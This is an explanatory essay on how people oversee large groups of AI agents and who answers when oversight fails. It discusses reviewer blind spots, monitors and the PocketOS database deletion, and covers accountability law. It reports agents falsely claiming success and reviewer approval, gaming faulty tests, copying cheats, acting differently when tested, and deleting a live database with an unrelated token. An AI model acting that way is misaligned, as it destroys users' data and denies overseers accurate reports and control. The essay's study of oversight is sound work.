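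Cureton and colleagues list 31 human contributors, so the project doesn't show how many agents one person can direct. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem gives a better idea of how little a person may need to read. Anthropic writes that Claude worked largely by itself for eleven days, and that people wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was already formalising the theorem by hand, looked for signs of cheating in the 13.4 million lines. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he had an agent find every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 it found. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof. Lean's kernel can check their proof in the same way, however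 many agents worked on it. It can't check what else the agents did, and Anthropic used separate safety controls for that.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, illustrates this with the claim that every prime number greater than two is odd. A careless or dishonest translation might add the condition that the number equals four. Lean would still accept the proof, because no prime number equals four and so no case could make the statement false. A person can spot the added condition in a one-line statement, but such errors are harder to find when the statement rests on hundreds of unfamiliar definitions.

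Programmers can use the same method when they can state precisely what a program must do. Lean (2026) describes a Google project in which developers write down the conditions under which risky code is safe, so that agents can write the code and prove that it meets those conditions.

Most office work has no such statement. To check a sales quote this way, someone would have to define formally what the customer needs, which discounts are reasonable and what the sales director promised on the phone. Writing that definition could take longer than writing the quote, and someone would still have to check the definition.

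A computer can check parts of the work, such as whether an invoice adds up, matches the purchase order and names a bank account on the supplier register. If such checks stopped half of the serious errors in the example, one an hour from the 20 agents would still get through. The remaining errors would be ones that no rule describes, such as a correctly calculated bill for work that nobody did, and someone checking 60 actions at random would still find only 3% of them.

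## AI agents that supervise other agents

A supervisor who can examine only 60 of 2,000 actions an hour could have other AI agents review the rest. These reviewers can read as fast as the first agents write, and the firm can add more of them as the work grows.

Suppose a purchasing department runs 200 agents in ten groups of twenty. An orchestrator in each group divides up the work and collects the results, and reviewer agents send faulty work back. The manager reads ten summaries a day and responds when a reviewer alerts her. Her span of control is ten orchestrators, plus any reviewers that report to her, while the ratio of agents to humans is over 200 to one. Whether she meaningfully supervises the 200 agents depends on what the reviewers miss and what the summaries leave out.

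### Who reports to the person

In a flat group, agents work as equals and share a record or a chat. The manager has to read it herself or hope that an agent alerts her. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and answer, but struggle with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy.

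In a hierarchy, worker agents receive defined requests, but everything the human manager learns comes through an orchestrator agent, and some of the manager's intention is lost as instructions are passed down. For example, an orchestrator that has misread a company's refund policy can assign the wrong work, accept it and report that everything is finished.

Managers can't safely rely on worker agents' own reports alone. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. At that rate, a manager whose agents complete 200 sessions a day would get about four seriously misleading reports daily.

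An independent reviewer agent reports directly to the human manager. It opens the invoices and bank records itself, and the orchestrator can't reword or withhold what it finds. Many companies give their internal auditors a similar direct line to the board, so that the finance director can't suppress a bad report. The disadvantage is that the manager may get too many alarms, because the orchestrator doesn't filter them.

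### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Two reviewers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are independent, meaning the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

Suppose instead that neither reviewer can recognise 5% of the errors, perhaps because both misunderstand the same tax rule. Each also misses one in 19 of the remaining errors at random, so each still misses 10% overall. The share that both miss is

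b + (1 − b) × q² = 0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)² ≈ 5.3%

where b is the share that neither can recognise and q is the chance that a reviewer misses any other error.

| Reviewers | Independent mistakes | Half of each reviewer's misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

If the 200 agents make 20 serious errors an hour, two independent reviewers let one error through every five hours. With the shared blind spot, they let through about one an hour, and adding a third reviewer hardly helps.

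*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes, and that agents tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong. An agent checking how another agent processed an invoice may therefore repeat its mistake if it reads the other agent's explanation before the invoice. A firm can make shared mistakes less likely by using a different company's model for the reviewer, giving the reviewer different evidence, or adding a fixed rule, such as comparing the invoice with the purchase order.

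A firm can also measure how often two reviewers miss the same errors by planting errors in the work they check. If it plants 100 errors and each reviewer misses ten, about one should get past both if their misses are independent. If six get past both, the pair's miss rate is 6% rather than about 1%.

The 1% figure also requires the manager to look at everything that either reviewer flags. Suppose the agents take 20,000 actions an hour, each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, and the manager can examine 60 flags. This table assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that she recognises every error she examines:

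| What reaches the manager | Flags an hour | Errors flagged, out of 20 | Errors she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything one reviewer flags | 418 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Anything either of two reviewers flags | 811 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Only what both reviewers flag | 24 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

Adding a second reviewer therefore makes things worse for her if either one can flag work alone. If both have to agree, she can read every flag, but almost four errors an hour never reach her. Reviewers could instead return flagged work to the agent that did it and send her only the disputes. She would then see few of her agents' errors and would need another way to learn what kinds of errors they make.

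### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Reviewers can check every part of a job without anyone checking the finished product. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on jobs where a safety goal conflicted with a business goal. In one job, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

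No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of $1,445. The budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases.

In the teams, a project-manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models studied, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of single agents' programs, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about 5 for the other two.

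Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency not to help in an emergency when others are present. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real patient data, so they discovered less of the harm. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said another agent should deal with it, argued that it didn't matter, or carried on without comment.

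Single agents caught more cases than teams, by an average of 24 points across all five models. This advantage fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. They assigned the team structures at random but not these behaviours, so the calculation can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

The second job was to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which the popular ones were mostly misinformation. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models:

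| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. Its instructions made it responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed it to change any file. Having a safety lead worked well on the sepsis job but by itself did almost nothing for the recommender, where diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap. Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable arrangement across the two jobs.

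Reviews were unreliable, whether the coders reviewed one another, each had its own reviewer, or the project manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the whole system's safety didn't reliably help either. A likely reason is that reviewers still approved one part at a time and weren't in charge of the finished program.

Two other changes failed on the sepsis job: making every coder personally responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager. The second failure shows the risk of relying on alarms, because agents can't report a problem they never looked for.

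Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. They tried adding an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside the normal chain of delegation, similar to the independent reviewer described above. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams with this lead scored higher on ethics than a single consultant agent, although another Claude model did the scoring.

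All the models in the study came from Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work, and no person supervised the teams. A human manager could have helped most by settling the conflict between the two goals. To do that, the manager would have needed to know early that no program could meet both, and a summary listing eight completed parts would not have shown this.

### Cheating that spreads after a reviewer catches it

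*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see one another's bad work. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to cheat to pass the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

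Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the choice of model can make a large difference.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, so agents that share a model don't always share a blind spot. But of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 still cheated. A manager who looked only at the reviewer's record would see a catch rate above 99% and might not realise that cheating was spreading. More attempts also give the reviewer more chances to miss one.

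Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings. In these networks, the cheating didn't carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, though, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were about twice as likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation.

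Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests that researchers test whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record stops cheating from spreading. The purchasing department could similarly keep rejected work out of the files that its agents consult. The manager would still want a private copy so that she can count the rejected attempts, which she can't do from the reviewer's catch rate alone.

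### Better answers and better supervision

Some ways of organising agents greatly improve their work. Lattimer and colleagues, who propose a field called agent management science, tested three arrangements on 23 difficult mathematical problems using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems and a team of four solved 57%. A phased organisation, in which agents explored different approaches and a team checked each promising answer, solved 78%.

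The phased organisation is meant to keep agents from settling on the same idea too soon, as people who collaborate tend to do. In another test, ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which one was better depended on the task.

A higher success rate saves the supervisor work, but she still doesn't know which answers are wrong. The wrong answers may also be harder for her to recognise, since they have already passed a team of checkers.

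Suppose one team of agents gets 90 of 100 jobs right and flags none of its ten failures, while another gets 80 right and flags 18 of its 20 failures. The first team gets more jobs right but lets through ten wrong results, compared with the second team's two. A firm might choose the first team if it pays for correct work, or the second if it has to pay for the damage errors cause. To compare how well people can supervise the two teams, the firm would also have to record how long someone spends on the 18 flagged jobs.

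### From dozens of agents to a thousand

Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that some groups of agents need little direction. Anthropic writes that the only human mathematical input to the dozens of agents was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as which theorem to finish soon. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

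The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each mathematical statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so any agent can look up what to work on next. The graph replaced much of the coordination that Peng or an orchestrator would otherwise have had to do.

Martin describes the later run with 1,000 agents as a simple hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks and shared notes in a database, and finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Anthropic gave them a head start with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof.

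Several checks replaced a human supervisor during the run. Lean checked the mathematics. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. An invalid proof or a blocked command wasted computer time but did no harm outside the sandbox. The purchasing agents can't work under the same conditions, because paying a supplier affects the outside world.

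Software falls somewhere in between. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, over nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. The compiler can build the Linux operating system, which is a demanding test, but passing it doesn't prove that every part of the compiler is correct, whereas Lean's check does prove this for a proof.

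### How well a company oversees its agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate computing power, and how well they can oversee what agents do on their systems and intervene. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices, track the measures and report incidents.

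Outside evaluators are useful because a company can easily make its oversight look better than it is. The company can truthfully report 100% coverage if a monitor reads every action, even if it recognises only half of the harmful ones. It can also report a perfect detection rate when the monitor recognises every harmful action but raises the alarm an hour after the money has gone. The manager of the purchasing department needs to know what share of harmful actions the oversight stops in time.

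That share can fall without any change in the monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that companies now commonly use language models to monitor agents' actions, written reasoning or both. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties of pre-release models that make this monitoring possible. Many are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

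Monitors can also fail when agents recognise that they are being tested. An agent may behave well during the test and differently at work, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Planting errors to measure reviewers is also less useful if the reviewers can tell which errors are planted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. A firm therefore can't rely on last year's catch rate after it switches to a new model.

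### Whether to outlaw large swarms

Davenport argued in September 2026 that one person can follow perhaps fewer than ten agents and that the law should ban large swarms. The first claim is plausible if following an agent means knowing what it is doing and why. Operators in the drone experiment had trouble with four drones, although nobody has tested a maximum for AI agents.

A ban would also address dangers that come from the group, such as the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by citing what its peers were doing. A person watching that agent alone might not have seen where the idea came from.

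The reply is that rules should require layers of checks rather than limit the number of agents. A ban on large swarms would presumably have prevented the second Fermat run, in which 1,000 agents had no internet access and a classifier examined every command. A limit of ten agents per person would still allow three unchecked agents to empty a company's bank account. Such a limit would also be hard to enforce, because agents can start subagents and a firm can appoint extra supervisors who don't review the agents' work.

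This reply is more convincing when the layers work in different ways. In the Fermat run, the layers were a proof checker, a sandbox and two kinds of monitoring, so one mistake was unlikely to get past them all. The purchasing department's orchestrators and reviewers may all run on one model and read the same records, so another layer of them would add approvals but might catch few additional errors.

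Lawmakers could instead restrict what a large group of agents may do until its operator has shown how many planted errors get past all the checks combined and how quickly a person can stop the whole group. A thousand agents could then work on a proof without such tests, while even a group of twenty could be kept off a payment system until its operator had done them. Inspectors would need the skill to judge the tests, whereas enforcing a ban mainly requires counting agents. Even if the checks work, firms and courts still have to decide which person is responsible for what the reviewers approve.

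## Who answers when supervision fails

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. To do so, it looked for a token, a code that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but Railway put no limits on what its tokens could do.

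Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups were stored on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that Crane, an experienced developer, was watching from his computer as an AI agent worked. Few employers could arrange closer supervision, but the data was gone before he understood what the agent was doing.

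### Who could have prevented it

At least five parties could have prevented the loss or kept it small, all of them before the agent started work:

| Party | Possible precaution |
|---|---|
| Crane, as the user | Keep the token where the agent couldn't find it |
| PocketOS, as the firm | Keep recent backups with a second provider |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Block destructive commands in software |
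| Anthropic, the model developer | Train the model to ask more reliably before deleting anything |
| Railway, the hosting provider | Limit each token to one purpose, ask for confirmation, and store backups separately |

Crane puts most of the blame on Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and on Railway, which stored backups in the same place as the original data. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane instead.

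Both sides can be right, since one party's failure doesn't excuse another's. A recent backup elsewhere would have limited the damage to a short disruption, whatever Railway did. But Railway could protect all its customers with one change. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

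When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a list of the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. A model can generate a plausible account of almost any event, so the list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. One rule the agent quoted forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule was apparently written with a different kind of accident in mind.

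Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, as saying that "the only accountable entity is the human being". By that standard, the agent can't be accountable, but people at any of five parties still could be.

### The same deletion with 50 agents

Suppose PocketOS had grown and one engineer oversaw 50 agents, each asking her to approve 16 actions a day. She would get 800 requests and have 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Suppose one agent asked to delete an unused test volume, but the long identifier it gave belonged to the live database's volume. If she approved the request, the live database would be deleted.

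Nobody approved the real deletion. In this version, the log shows that the engineer approved it, so an investigator could identify a responsible person within minutes. But the engineer was hardly better able than Crane to prevent the loss. To discover that the volume held live data, she would have had to look up the identifier and read how Railway separates test systems from live ones. The request included neither piece of information, and she had 799 other requests to handle.

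### How accountability gaps arise

An accountability gap exists when someone is harmed and no person or firm can fairly or effectively be held to account. It can arise in several ways, and the engineer's case involves more than one.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict roughly what it will do. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker and user may be unable to do this, so it seems unfair to blame them.

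This argument doesn't fit the PocketOS case well. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would search that particular file for a token, but the general danger was well known. Crane himself lists earlier incidents, including one in which a user told a Cursor agent not to run anything and it ran more commands anyway. Matthias's argument would fit better if, say, two competing firms' pricing agents began to raise prices together without being told to, and nobody had seen agents do this before.

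A gap can also arise when many people each contribute a little to a failure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the "many-hands problem" and argues that AI agents make it worse, because several firms share control and knowledge and none of them sees the whole risk. PocketOS was using an agent without knowing what its Railway token could do. Railway knew that its tokens had no limits but didn't know that an agent would find one of PocketOS's.

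Responsibility can also be unclear within a single firm. James Cook, who advises companies on AI at IBM, gave Aquino the example of an agent that handles questions about parental leave. It explains the policy, calculates the employee's entitlement, suggests a plan and files the request. If the employee ends up with the wrong leave, the fault could lie with human resources, the IT department, the compliance team or whoever owns the process.

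In the engineer's case, the more obvious danger is that the firm blames the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. If PocketOS dismissed the engineer, everyone might feel that somebody had answered for the deletion, but her successor would face the same 800 requests a day.

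Finally, there may be no record of who authorised what. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, and counted how many clearly described each part of the system:

| Part of the system | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Records of what it did | 37 |
| Where someone can stop it | 6 |
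| Independent checks of its work | 4 |
| Recovery from mistakes | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, and they note that firms may have controls they don't describe in public. Still, outsiders can find out what an agent can do far more easily than who will put things right when it fails.

Even a good technical record can fail to show whether an agent had authority to act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current systems can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. PocketOS's token was technically valid, but nobody at PocketOS had authorised anyone to delete the database with it.

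### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define what a person needs to be properly responsible for an autonomous system. The best-known account, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions for "meaningful human control". Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply both to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026).

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. If the engineer approves everything, a dangerous request has the same result as a harmless one, so her approval adds nothing to tracking.

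The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough measure of this. People who saw only a short description approved harmless actions 37 percentage points more often than unsafe ones. With the best screen, the gap was 62 points. It would be 100 for a perfect overseer and zero for someone who approved everything.

Tracking also depends on which reasons one considers. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly yet drive too fast for an owner who cares most about getting home safely. PocketOS's agent responded to a proximal reason, the credential that didn't match, but not to a distal one, the company's purpose of looking after its customers' bookings.

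Approving actions one at a time is a poor way to protect distal reasons. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a professor's email and calendar. It declines meetings when the slot is taken or the topic seems minor, and each refusal is reasonable. Over a week, though, most refusals fall on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern, but she wouldn't find it by reading each refusal on its own.

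The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designed or operates the system understands what it can do and can take moral responsibility for it. The engineer doesn't meet this condition, because she doesn't know what the token allows, and it isn't clear that anyone else meets it. In the real case, the knowledge was split between Railway and PocketOS, and two people who each understand only part of the system don't meet the condition.

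So the 50-agent arrangement fails on tracing and does badly on tracking. Meaningful control of 50 agents might still be possible under a different arrangement. If PocketOS had given its agents no way to reach the live database, the system would have tracked the company's most important reason whatever the engineer approved. And if a manager had tested those limits and signed off on them, somebody would have understood them and been able to answer for them.

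In what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight, the supervisor writes instructions before the agents start. These state what the agents are for, what they may not do, which values should guide them when the rules don't cover a case, and when they must return a decision to her. Afterwards, she reads the results for patterns and revises the instructions. This takes much less attention per action than approving each one. But someone still has to read the results, and Baum and colleagues warn that a supervisor without support will fail at this even if the system is well designed.

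### Responsibility for choosing the ratio

Somebody at PocketOS decided that one engineer would oversee 50 agents, or allowed it to happen. The firm can be responsible for that choice even if it didn't foresee the deletion. On this view, there need not be a gap in responsibility, because one can always ask the firm why it thought one person was enough.

Baum and colleagues support this with a theory based on earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener. They distinguish being answerable from being blameworthy. Someone who is answerable owes an explanation to those entitled to demand one, such as the rental firms that lost their bookings. PocketOS might justify its ratio by showing that its engineers had caught 98 of 100 planted deletions while overseeing 50 agents. Or it might admit the ratio was wrong but offer an excuse, perhaps that Railway had misdescribed its tokens. If it can do neither,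 its customers have grounds to blame it.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and they had none if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Kiener replies that an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm also counts as an opportunity. The engineer had no chance to notice the danger when acting, but the firm could have taken precautions each time it added an agent. The firm is therefore answerable even if it did nothing wrong, which Kiener calls strict moral answerability.

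Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Railway and PocketOS can both be fully answerable for the same loss, because holding one responsible doesn't make the other less so. The remaining problem is the order in which to question them, which Baum and colleagues consider manageable. But a rental firm that writes to five parties, each of which blames the others, might not notice much difference between an abundance and a gap.

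The reply works well against Matthias's version of the gap, but Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who supervises agents, and say it needs more work before it can cover institutions or groups of interacting agents. A firm may also never have chosen its ratio. The engineer may have started with ten agents, taken over twenty from a colleague who left, and gained the rest as her agents started subagents. The firm can then answer only for failing to notice the increase. Baum and colleagues also treat compensation as a separate question from explanation.

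### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers high-risk systems. Their makers, which the Act calls providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Gardhouse and colleagues set out, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly
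- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 sets no ratio of systems to people. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. For certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police, border and asylum authorities. Article 14 doesn't limit how many identifications a person may check in an hour.

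None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), but the Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products.

Many agents will fall outside the rules even then. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules* lists employment, education and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count, but one that maintains car-rental software probably wouldn't. Companies that supply the tools an agent uses can also fall outside the Act, because it treats them as neither model providers nor system providers. Railway seems to have played that role in the deletion.

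The Act's requirements for deployers, the firms that use a system, matter most for the ratio. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties don't clearly oblige deployers to implement the provider's oversight measures. Baum and colleagues read the same article of the Act more strictly, because it also requires technical and organisational measures to ensure that a firm uses the system as instructed.

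If the engineer's agents were high-risk, her case could depend on which reading applies. Suppose the provider's instructions said that one person should oversee at most ten agents. A firm that gave her 50 would probably be breaking the law on the stricter reading, but on the other it might have done enough by choosing a competent engineer. Either way, a provider that wanted to sell more agents would have little reason to write such a limit.

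Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that a stop button is much use with agents. Someone has to press it in time, or specify in advance what should trigger it, and there has to be a safe state to return to. Crane had nine seconds, and for several days it wasn't clear whether the old state still existed.

### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people generally can't provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can point to the human overseer when critics object to the algorithm and blame the overseer when the algorithm fails, so official policy then supports the crumple zone Elish described.

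A firm with one engineer for 50 agents could appear to comply with Article 14 by showing an inspector her qualifications, her training certificate and a working stop button. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so this evidence alone shouldn't satisfy it. But an inspector can check a certificate in a minute, while testing whether the engineer catches mistakes takes far longer. Baum and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own proposal, which firms could turn into "oversight theatre" by writing rules and keeping inspection records that change nothing.

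Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Before putting an algorithm to use, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. Baum and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm should wait to deploy a high-risk agent until it can make the agent properly overseeable. By the same reasoning, a firm would test whether the engineer can supervise 50 agents before assigning them to her. The objection is that a small firm may be unable to afford such a test for every new agent.

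### Agency and negligence

PocketOS's software agent was not an agent in the legal sense, because a legal agent is a person who acts for someone else, and courts don't treat an AI system as a person. Anyone harmed therefore has to pursue the people or firms involved. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed.

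A company that sells AI can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the claim that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. If such claims succeed, a supplier may share liability with the firm that uses its product.

Negligence law asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. Blycha and colleagues argue that firms can't defend themselves by pointing out that agents are unpredictable. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have made it widely known that agents take unauthorised and irreversible actions.

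Reasonable care depends partly on what a precaution costs. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, it is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agents have a 5% chance each year of destroying data worth $400,000, an expected loss of $20,000. A separate backup costs $3,000 a year and would prevent nearly all of it, so a firm without one looks negligent. Hiring a second engineer, so that each oversees 25 agents, costs $120,000. If this halved the risk, it would save only $10,000 a year, and the test wouldn't require it.

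With these invented figures, negligence law would give PocketOS reason to buy a backup and leave the ratio at 50. But if the agents handled payments and the expected loss were $500,000 a year, halving it would save $250,000 a year, and failing to hire the second engineer could be negligent.

Public bodies face a further difficulty, because an official's approval may not legally count as a decision if the official didn't read what was approved. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian federal court held by majority that a computer-generated letter didn't record a decision, because a decision requires an authorised officer to go through a mental process and reach a conclusion. A citizen might use that reasoning to challenge the approvals of an official who accepts hundreds of an agent's proposals without reading them, though no court seems to have ruled on the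 argument.

### Directors and developers

Company directors can be liable for failing to monitor. In *Caremark* (1996), a court in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting serious problems to them. *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) applied this to an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Its board had no system for monitoring food safety, and the court allowed a shareholder's claim to proceed.

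By analogy, a board whose company depends on agents should know roughly how many each person oversees and how often serious errors get through. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors should also know about agents that staff use without approval. But shareholders rarely win these cases, because they have to show bad faith. A board that received regular reports and misjudged them would probably not be liable. Any damages usually go to the company, so the rental firms would get nothing.

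A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 tests developers' duties. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, the rental firms might have a claim under it, though perhaps not PocketOS, which was using the agent itself. The law would give developers a stronger reason to build models that stop and ask. It would do less to reduce the engineer's workload, because the developer doesn't decide how many agents she oversees.

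### Comparing the remedies

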